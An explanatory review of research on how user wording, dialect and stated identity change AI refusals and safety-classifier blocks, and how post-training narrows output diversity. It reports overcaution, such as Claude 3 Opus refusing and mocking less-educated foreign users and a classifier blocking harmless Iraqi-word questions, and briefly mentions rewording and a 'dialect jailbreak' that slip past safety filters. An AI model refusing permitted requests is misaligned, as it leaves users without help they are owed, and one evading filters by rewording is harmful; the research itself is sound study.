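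Abuse can also end the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to close a chat in its app when a user is persistently abusive. On 12 November 2026, a new Anthropic usage rule took effect that prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, and NEWStalk 870 reports that breaking it can lead to a ban. Neither measure is aimed at a user who swears once in frustration. But if Claude closes a chat, the user can't get any more help there, however good its earlier answers were.

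## How wording and apparent identity change refusals

A model may refuse a polite, harmless request because of how the user writes or who they say they are. Researchers have found large effects of this kind in a few older models and in some of the filters that screen text for AI products. The newest models rarely refuse harmless requests written in standard language, but few tests cover dialect or slang.

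### Two kinds of error

An unusual style could lead to false refusals or to the opposite error, answering a harmful request. To see how, suppose a model gives each request a danger score $z$ and refuses when the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The two error rates are

$$\text{false refusals} = P(z > \tau \mid \text{harmless}), \qquad \text{harmful answers} = P(z \le \tau \mid \text{harmful}).$$

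In an invented example, harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 4. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.

| Effect of an unusual style on the scores | False refusals (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Adds 1 to every score | 15.9 | 0.1 |
| Subtracts 1 from every score | 0.1 | 15.9 |
| Doubles the spread | 15.9 | 15.9 |

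A style would raise the scores if it makes users seem suspicious and lower them if it makes users seem innocent. A style the model has trouble interpreting might spread the scores out, which would raise both error rates. If researchers test only harmless requests, the second and fourth rows look the same.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives both rates. Through the API with no system prompt, the model refused 0.09% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and gave harmful help in response to 3.7% of harmful ones. With the system prompt from Claude's own app, false refusals rose to 0.47% and harmful answers fell to 1.5%. This is what one would expect if the app's safety instructions made the model a little more suspicious of everyone. (The API figures also include runs with reasoning switched off, which the app does not allow.)

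Even the higher false-refusal rate is under five in a thousand. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) likewise found that six models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 sol, refused almost none of the harmless prompts in the older public tests. Anthropic tested requests in seven languages but gives no separate figures for dialect, slang or misspelt text.

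On harmful requests, Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, found that stylistic rewording can lower refusal rates.

### Claude 3 Opus and less-educated users

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether a user's background affects a model's answers to ordinary questions. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short first-person biography before each question and varied the user's education, command of English and country. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers adapted a few from the web pages of real doctoral students.

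The models could reply only with one of the listed answers. Any reply that didn't endorse one counted as a refusal. The table shows the percentage of questions the models refused, averaged over both sets.

| User described in the biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
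| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude refused about 11% of questions when the user's biography described a less-educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6% for the control group, which had no biography. Neither trait made much difference by itself. Only Claude refused users with both traits more often, while the other two models refused them slightly less often than the control group. *Study*, the MIT News article on the research, incorrectly attributes the increase to the models in general.

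When Claude refused a less-educated user, its reply was condescending, patronising or mocking 43.74% of the time. The figure was under 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models. One reply began, "Well shucks, them's some mighty big scientific words". This looks like style mirroring exaggerated into caricature, and it suggests that in some of the "refusals" Claude was playing along with the biography instead of choosing an answer.

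Other replies were ordinary refusals. Claude told some users that it could not answer confidently "based on the background you shared", although it answered the same question correctly for a more educated user. It also refused to answer less-educated users from Iran or Russia on certain subjects, including nuclear power, weapons, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that post-training may have rewarded models for withholding answers that could mislead someone. That would explain the replies that cited the user's background, but hardly the mockery.

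All three models date from early 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The study also varied stated identity, not writing style. GPT-4 may have put some clumsy English into the biographies of people who "speak poor English", but the questions never changed. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot like this, but saved memory can supply the same details.

Recent models can be curt for other reasons. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines how 16 models word their refusals. Most of the models took a negative stance in 55% to 91% of their refusals, and none ever hedged. These figures are averages for each model, so they don't show whether the tone depends on the user.

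### Model, task, persona and wording

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared identity with the model, task and prompt version as possible causes of false refusals. It tested 16 open-weight models on three tasks, with 15 personas and nine versions of the prompt. A typical prompt asked how "a Black person" or "an atheist person" would label a text, so the persona was a viewpoint for the model to adopt rather than a description of the user.

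The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.4% of the time and Qwen 2.5 32B never refused. Averaged over all models, the refusal rate was 14.7% for rating offensiveness, 5.6% for rating politeness and 1.4% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

Among the personas, the average refusal rate ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. It was 12.3% for a white person, so the models seem to have refused more often when asked to speak for any race, rather than for Black people in particular. Some of these refusals are defensible, since a person asked how Black people in general would rate an insult might also decline.

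Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research probably overestimated the effect of personas. Wording ranked low, but the nine prompts affected different models in opposite ways. Some prompts allowed the model to explain its answer, while others allowed only a label. Qwen 1.5 32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts that allowed an explanation, compared with 17.3% of all offensiveness prompts. If those prompts made up a third of the total, as the balanced design implies, they account for nearly all of its refusals. Llama 2 13B showed the opposite pattern, refusing 74.3% of the prompts that allowed an explanation and 87.4% overall.

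The nine versions differed only in phrasing and strictness, and none contained slang, dialect or typos, so the study doesn't show that style has little effect on refusals. Its results show that a finding from one model may not carry over to another, even within the same family. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, refused almost nothing.

### Saying who you are and sounding like it

A user can tell a model outright that he is Black, or the model can infer it from his dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026) compared these two cues in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B to complete about 2,200 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man. In others, the user made no such claim, but the instruction was in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

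Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. The gap almost disappeared when users wrote in dialect instead of stating their race. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", because dialect doesn't trigger safety filters that react to explicit words such as "Black".

Their own counts suggest a less dramatic explanation, which is that Gemma often treated the prompt as incomplete. The prompts were sentence openings, such as "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". Of the 1,743 replies they classed as refusals, only 38 cited a rule or policy. The other 98% were soft refusals, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

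| What Gemma received | Soft refusals | Approximate share of replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm Black Male", standard English | 630 | 29 |
| White or Singaporean claim, standard English (average) | 424 | 19 |
| No claim, African American English | 116 | 5 |
| No claim, standard English | 95 | 4 |
| No claim, Singapore English | 16 | 1 |

The last three rows give the fairest test of dialect, because the user makes no claim about identity in them. African American English led to slightly more soft refusals than standard English, so it didn't help users avoid refusals, while Singapore English led to fewer. The largest difference is between prompts with and without a biography, whoever the biography describes. The gap between "Black" and "white" is still a fault, because the rest of the prompt was identical, but it consists mostly of unnecessary requests for clarification.

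Other tests of dialect also give different results for different models. *PARSE*, the thesis discussed earlier, found that dialect and typos together greatly increased false refusals in the small Llama 3.2. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 11% of prompts in both African American and standard English when given the two versions together. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost no prompts in either dialect.

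### Filters outside the model

Many products also have a safety classifier, a separate program that scores text and can block a request or a reply. One may have stopped Opus 5's unfinished documents. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects and may react more strongly to individual words.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested three text classifiers that can screen requests to image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful descriptions from standard American English into five dialects. For comparison, they added typos to each original description until it differed from the unaltered text as much as the dialect version did, as measured by a model of text and images. The table shows the results for African American English.

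| Classifier | Harmless text flagged: standard (%) | Dialect (%) | Typos (%) | Harmful text missed: standard (%) | Dialect (%) | Typos (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6 | 32.4 | 15.6 | 28.4 | 11.9 | 32.2 |
| LatentGuard | 3.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 62.7 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 71.2 |

Dialect made NSFW-T and LatentGuard flag more text, both harmless and harmful, while OpenAI's classifier flagged slightly less. Typos made all three miss more harmful text, and in LatentGuard they also raised false alarms almost as much as dialect did. This resembles the last row of the invented example, in which an unfamiliar style blurs the scores. Kim and colleagues describe the effect of typos as negligible, which is fair for false alarms in the other two classifiers but not for LatentGuard.

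NSFW-T flagged 43.8% of harmless descriptions in Chicano English, a variety spoken by many Mexican Americans, but Indian English did not change the rate and Jamaican English lowered it. Particular words may have affected the scores more than grammar did. The score for one description of a boy on a skateboard rose from 0.05 to 0.92 when "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff". No native speakers checked the rewrites, so real speakers might not use the words that raised the scores.

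*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that classifiers built to judge requests to a chatbot detect implied hatred largely through words for groups of people, such as "gay" and "black", and that the same words cause their false alarms. Detecting hate speech was not these classifiers' usual task.

*Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 systems on standard Arabic and Iraqi dialect. In three separate runs, Claude Fable 5 refused seven harmless questions about the meaning of everyday Iraqi words, including those for "now", "good" and "children". Anthropic's interface labelled each question a "cyber" violation and returned no text. Fable 5 refused nothing in standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems, including Opus 5, refused nothing in either variety.

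The empty replies and the label suggest that a classifier blocked the questions, not Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's own tests, which found a false refusal rate of 0.01% through the API, would not have revealed this because they left out the extra safeguards that run in the finished product. Omitting those safeguards can make a product look more helpful than it is, since the user gets no answer whichever part of the system refuses.

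Dialect alone can't explain the seven refusals, because Fable 5 answered the other 93 multiple-choice questions on the Iraqi dialect and Iraq. Not every less common language causes refusals, either. *HealMed* (2026) asked medical questions in nine languages, with 400 responses in each. GPT-4o refused 2.0% of the time in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, and those two languages accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time overall, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

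### Guessing intent or lacking practice

One explanation for these effects is that a model treats style as evidence of the user's purpose. A slangy question about a medicine might seem to come from someone who plans to misuse it, while the same question in formal English might seem to come from a nurse. These inferences may be right on average, but they would penalise every honest person who writes in the suspect style.

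The other explanation is that developers do most safety training in standard prose, so the model has had little practice telling harmless requests from harmful ones in other styles. Alseelawi and Aljumaily favour this explanation for the Iraqi words, and Panda and Rai suggest something similar. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that sentence length did not explain why models refused harmless requests more often in some languages than others. It suggests that informal language and idioms may be responsible, though it did not vary these directly.

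The two explanations make different predictions.

| Test | If the model guesses intent | If it lacks practice with the style |
|---|---|---|
| State the user's identity in standard English | Refusals change | Refusals stay the same |
| Ask in dialect about something nobody could misuse | Refusals stay the same | Refusals may change |
| Add a clear, harmless purpose in the same dialect | The effect shrinks | Most of the effect remains |

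Claude 3 Opus's refusals fit the first explanation better, because a biography changed its answers to questions in standard English. Its refusal to discuss nuclear power with less-educated Iranians seems to reflect a guess about their intent, but many of its other refusals seem to reflect a guess about what the user could understand. The Iraqi questions fit the second explanation, since asking what the word for "now" means has no obvious criminal purpose.

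Kim and colleagues also trained a small classifier. When they trained it only on standard English, it flagged harmless text in dialect more often than harmless text in standard English, by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, the gap was close to zero. This shows that missing examples can cause the problem, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because those examples also teach a classifier that dialect doesn't predict harm. The test was also easy, since GPT-5.4 had written the dialect in both the training and test examples. In *AfriGuard* (2026), classifiers trained on both English and African languages still did better in English.

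A better experiment would vary identity and style separately. Haq and Saldías never combined a stated identity with a dialect, so they could not tell whether "I'm Black" has the same effect in African American English as in standard English. The experiment would also need both harmful and harmless requests, to separate refusals caused by suspicion from those caused by confusion. It should repeat each request, because refusals are partly random. Jordan found between 9 and 144 prompts per model that the model refused on some tries and answered on others. Jordan also recorded blocks by a company's classifier separately from the model's own refusals, which is essential if the two have different causes.

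Researchers could also examine activations in open-weight models. Jordan cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent how harmful a request is separately from whether to refuse it. If slang strengthens the harm signal, the model is classifying the request as more dangerous, as it would if it were inferring intent. If slang affects only the refusal signal, the model is reacting to the style without changing its estimate of harm.

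## How assistant training narrows the range of a model's answers

Researchers broadly agree that post-training, which settles a model on one character, makes its answers more alike. They disagree about how much useful variety it removes and whether a better prompt can bring it back. A good model gives the same answer about a safe dose of paracetamol however the question is spelt, but variety is more useful when people ask for a poem, a café name or ideas for a school project.

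### Measuring output diversity

To measure output diversity, researchers usually send a model the same prompt many times and pass the answers to an embedding model, which turns each answer into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For $k$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_k$, diversity is the average distance between pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)\bigr).$$

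Suppose a model writes three metaphors about time. Two compare it to a river and have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to each other. The third compares it to a thief and has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others. The distances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, so $D$ is about 0.23. Three identical answers would score 0.

The score says nothing about quality, and gibberish would do very well on it. This matters for much of the evidence below.

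### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested language models on tasks where being predictable should hurt performance. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions of it, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's chat model. The others came from Tulu 3, an open recipe that trains a model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning.

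The first task was to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly preferred 7, as people do, and Meta's chat model picked it most of the time. The base models also picked 7 most often, but their answers were much closer to an even spread. Larger models did worse than smaller ones.

When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, their overall counts of each number evened out, and the large Tulu models came closer to an equal spread than their base model. The post-trained models did this by avoiding repeats. They most often produced none, while the base models typically produced three. A random sequence of this kind usually has about three repeats, and only about one in 650 has none.

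In rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek, the models played against a program that had access to the probability of each move and chose the best reply. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, example answers only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
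| Tulu, with answer pairs added | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, all three stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The program found Meta's chat model in 69% of rounds of hide-and-seek, and the base model in about 25%. This is a worst case, because a human opponent would first have to discover the model's habits. A model that can run code could also use a random number generator. The games are stronger evidence that post-training makes a model predictable than that this predictability does much harm.

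For the last task, three of the 70-billion-parameter models wrote four-line poems on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and people recruited online compared the poems in pairs. They judged the base model's work the most original on all four topics, but never the most pleasant. If the three models were equally original, the base model would come first on all four topics about once in 81 tries. One of its coffee poems began "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of Tulu's began "Rich aroma fills the air".

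People's overall preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If such preferences guide training, models would probably write more poems about rich aromas. The base model's poems were also unpopular, with a median rank between tenth and eleventh out of 15, although one won its contest.

### Where in training the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much output diversity Olmo 3 lost at each stage of post-training, sampling 16 answers per prompt from its published snapshots on 15 tasks. The Think version reasons before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and the RL-Zero version skips the first two stages. Changes in diversity are given in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

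| Version | Example answers | Answer pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

Think learned from examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues think this is why Think lost so much more variety at the first stage. That's plausible, but the two versions aren't independent, because Instruct began its training from the already narrowed Think model and regained some of the variety.

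Users may not notice the narrowing, because it affected ideas more than words. On a story-writing task, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while $D$ fell from 0.54 to 0.20 as the stories became more alike.

Switching off Think's reasoning did not restore the variety of its answers. The researchers conclude that changing how a model is used can't solve the problem alone, but their experiment doesn't fully support this because they didn't try different prompts or remove the chat template.

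### The chat template as a cue

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small chat models the same instructions twice, once inside the chat template's usual hidden markers and once as bare text. Across nine tasks, the bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of 45 comparisons. When Llama 3 8B completed short stories, for example, the diversity score $D$ doubled from 0.19 to 0.38 without the template. In another test, a model asked for 1,024 random news items wrote almost entirely about science when the template was present. Without it, the model also wrote about sport, health and politics.

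The specific markers hardly mattered. Answers were still less varied with meaningless markers, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", than with a bare instruction. So the layout of a conversation seems to be enough to narrow the output. This fits the persona selection model, in which anything that looks like a chat is evidence that the assistant should answer.

Some of the extra variety may be worthless, however. Claude Opus 4.6 answered an unformatted request for a cat poem with a code notebook, and a set of answers that included a few notebooks would score very well on $D$. Yun and colleagues trained a small Llama model on chat examples and tested it with and without the chat template. Without the template, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24% and its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%, but its score on short programming tasks rose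 from 16% to 30%.

A mismatch between training and use seems to explain part of the loss. When the researchers trained the model on the same instructions without markers and then used it without them, it scored 44% on mathematics and 31% on instructions. Its answers were still more varied than the templated model's on most tasks. Templates also have uses that these single-message tests don't cover, such as keeping the speakers in a long conversation apart.

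Asking for creativity inside the template made travel suggestions more varied than they were with the bare instruction, barely changed stories, and made book recommendations much more repetitive.

### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that switching between different companies' assistants adds less variety than one might hope, because the assistants are narrow in similar ways. They took 100 open-ended requests based on real ones, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they report in detail.

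For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from unrelated companies, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise phone cases. When the 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers appeared to form two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

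These similarities seem very high next to the researchers' reference point of about 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to one question will look alike by that standard. They reanalysed pairs of the original answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief. The typical similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8.

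In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the effect is real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests. The current version of the paper acknowledges that its reference point is "not a matched baseline".

Counting ideas directly avoids having to choose a threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

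If 30 pupils each asked a chatbot for a metaphor about time, about 24 would get one that used a river. It is unknown whether 30 pupils working alone would use rivers less often, and they might not, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but didn't use them because they suspected that most had come from a chatbot.

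Neither study compares these models with their base versions, so neither shows that post-training caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they mention shared training data as one possibility. A base model may already favour rivers, in which case post-training would only need to strengthen that preference.

### How raters' taste can narrow a model

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest that this narrowing could arise because the people who rate answers for training have a typicality bias, a preference for text that feels familiar. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to process.

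For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the reference model, for instance the base model, gives to answer $y$. Typical text has a high probability, so the rating can be written as

$$R(y) = q(y) + \alpha \log p(y) + c,$$

where $q$ is the answer's real quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias and $c$ is noise that depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning then raises the expected rating, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. The best solution to that problem, written $p^*$, is known:

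$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Putting the first formula into the second turns the bias term into an extra power of $p$. The noise cancels, since it is the same for every answer to a prompt. This leaves

$$p^*(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{q(y)/\beta}, \qquad \text{where } \gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta.$$

Equally good answers keep their original proportions when there is no bias ($\gamma = 1$), but any bias raises $\gamma$ above 1 and makes the more common answer even more common. Suppose two jokes are equally good, the reference model tells them 60% and 40% of the time, and $\gamma$ is 3. Since $0.6^3 = 0.216$ and $0.4^3 = 0.064$, the trained model tells the first joke about 77% of the time ($0.216 / 0.280$) and the second about 23%.

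The effect is much larger when there are many possible answers. If one joke starts with a 10% probability and 90 others have 1% each, the same power gives the first joke a probability of about 92%. This may be why the range of answers narrows so much for open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers of similar quality.

Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence of the bias in HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores, they found that raters considered the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model as the reference and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for $\gamma$, because they are based on the average probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Correctness is also only part of quality, so raters might be right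 to prefer a typical answer if it is clearer or better organised.

Much of the diversity is lost before training uses anyone's ratings, which is a bigger difficulty for the typicality-bias explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' own test of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, poem diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers, and then to 10.8% after training on answer pairs. More than two thirds of the drop therefore came at the first stage, as in the Think version of Olmo. Example answers written by other chatbots may pass on the bias, but the formula doesn't include this effect. Typicality bias is probably one of several causes.

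*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. AI judges now do some of the rating used in training, so a stronger preference could narrow models' answers further.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling aims to get more varied answers from a trained model by asking for several at once. For example, the user (or the software) asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A typical reply to that request is a varied set of jokes, so the model's tendency to give typical replies now favours variety. To get rarer answers, the user can ask only for those with a probability below 10%.

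Zhang and colleagues show the difference with stories that begin "Without a goodbye". A direct request kept producing stories about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. The new prompt produced one story about a friend's email about moving to Patagonia, another about the last star in the universe going out, and a third about a DJ collapsing behind the turntables.

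Verbalized sampling increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 Sonnet and other models. In the Tulu test, it kept about 67% of the base model's diversity, while a direct request kept 24%. Larger models gained more diversity. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, mostly in smaller models.

It isn't clear how much the probabilities add. In a study for the same paper, people rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

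| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for five at once gave nearly all of the gain, though poems and stories also benefited from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities had little advantage on simple questions with many correct answers. After 50 answers, GPT-4o had covered 90% of the possibilities when asked for a plain list and 84% when asked for probabilities too. Llama 8B did about equally well either way.

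Rewording a request also has some effect on newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues told their 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to think of the obvious metaphor and avoid it. Among answers whose main idea could be identified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and many more answers had no clear idea. Prompts can evidently make a model's most common answer less frequent, but it is less certain that they add new ones.

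### Chatbots and web search

Variety also matters for factual questions, where a narrow model might keep repeating the same few points about a subject. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study they revised in 2026, tested 27 systems on 155 topics, including K-pop and nuclear weapons. They asked about each topic in 200 different ways, split the answers into separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$, the effective number of different claims is

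$$N = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

A system that made 100 claims equally often would score 100. One that made the same 100 claims but mostly repeated a few would score lower.

GPT-5, the most varied system tested, had an average variety score of 2,621, about 16% below the 3,110 for the first 40 pages of a Google search. But in every family except Qwen, newer versions generally made more varied claims than older ones. Letting a model read search results before answering increased variety by about 70% on average. Smaller models were more varied than larger ones.

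This is encouraging, but it measures something different from $D$ because the wording of the request changed each time. A model could answer each wording in one fixed way and still do well. Wright and colleagues also counted claims without checking whether they were true, so errors may account for some of the web pages' lead. They tested no base models, so their results can't show whether post-training caused the gap between chatbots and search.

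### Variety among good answers

The main reply to all this is that variety has no value in itself. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, proposed counting only answers that are both different and usable:

$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of different valid answers}}{\text{number of answers}}.$$

Suppose a base model writes ten programs. Three of them run, and each does something different, so the model scores 0.3. A post-trained model also writes ten programs. Nine of them run, but they do only five different things, so it scores 0.5 even though its working programs are more alike.

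Shypula and colleagues tested Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks. Models trained on preferences produced working programs that were less varied, but they produced so many more of them that their working programs covered more variety overall than those of the base models. The preference-trained models also produced more variety among good stories on 100 prompts, with another language model judging quality.

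Olmo gives similar results. On school mathematics, the Think model got 93% of single attempts right and the base model 56%. Given 16 attempts per problem, both solved at least 94% of the problems, so post-training had mainly made the model more reliable. On one set of programming tasks, more than half of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, though, 83% of the loss was in the variety of correct answers.

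Think's and Instruct's stories beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, but a language model did the judging. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research showing that such judges prefer typical AI style to the unpredictability of human writing and agree poorly with professional writers, so the 97% figure probably overstates how much better the post-trained models' stories are. Even so, RL-Zero, which kept nearly all of its variety, wrote stories no better than the base model's.

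Base models are also harder to direct, since they may continue a request instead of answering it, and they haven't learned to refuse dangerous requests. West and Potts say they aren't calling for the public release of large untested base models. They add that skill at unpredictable play could be a safety concern because it is useful for deception.

### Which tasks need which

An assistant-trained model's narrower range of answers is clearly better for questions with a correct answer and for advice that affects someone's health. Patients don't benefit from a model that recommends seeing a doctor only three times out of five.

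Post-training makes models better at predicting people's choices in some settings and worse in others. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 real human decisions. In bargaining and other multi-round games, the base models predicted better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained models did. In single-round games and lotteries, the post-trained models predicted better. The researchers' explanation is that post-trained models predict that people will behave as they should, which works until players start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves. Anyone simulating a long negotiation therefore has good reason to use a base model.

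In creative work, an assistant suits a person who wants one agreeable poem for a birthday card. Its narrower range is a disadvantage for people who want many different drafts or a strange one, and for readers who see the work of thousands of people using the same few models. People who want variety or strangeness can use a base model if they are willing to throw most of its output away. Otherwise, they can ask an assistant for several answers at once, which recovers part of the variety and keeps the assistant's refusals and reliability.

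The loss of diversity is hardest to assess on contested questions. The diversity of Think's answers fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed moral and political subjects. Its answers still contradicted one another fairly often, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was presenting several views or was inconsistent. A web search, or a chatbot that has read the results of one, is still a better source for someone who wants to know what the different sides believe.

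The right amount of variety depends on the request, so a single setting will be wrong for many requests. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) sorts requests by the kind of variety they call for and increases it only where sameness is unwanted. Two proofs of one theorem, for example, should reach the same conclusion by different methods, and a general score such as $D$ doesn't show whether the conclusion or the method has changed. Judges given the type of task matched people's ratings of variety better than embeddings did, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.81.

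## Training a steadier assistant, and what it costs

Most people never write a system prompt, and many will keep typing carelessly, so developers have tried to make the model itself steadier. They have trained it on messy prompts, trained it to answer different versions of a prompt in the same way, or given the assistant a fuller character. A model trained to ignore how people write may also refuse more often, give less varied answers or ignore a style that the user asked for.

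### Misspelt Arabic in Jais 3

In Arabic, a small typo often produces another real word. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on six open Arabic models, gives an example from an earlier Jais model. A question about the physical benefits of fasting (*al-siyām*) had one wrong letter, which changed "fasting" to "the hunter" (*al-sayyād*), and the model described the benefits of hunting. When native speakers altered questions in other ways, the earlier model almost always interpreted them correctly.

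Native speakers wrote 1,392 seed prompts for training the new models. Of these, 893 contained false premises or misspellings, including missing dots, words run together and dialect mixed into standard Arabic. The other 499 were moral or practical dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, wrote five variants of each seed, and the developers removed near-duplicates, leaving 6,000 prompts.

Gemma then answered each prompt once, reasoning first in half the cases. Three judge models from different families checked whether each answer addressed the intended question and rejected 14.5%, leaving 5,131 examples. In a manual check of 100 of them, 97 were correct.

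This filter may have removed the most useful cases. An answer fails the filter when Gemma misreads the question, so the remaining examples are those Gemma could already handle. Slips that produce real words, which were the earlier model's main weakness, probably failed more often than ordinary typos.

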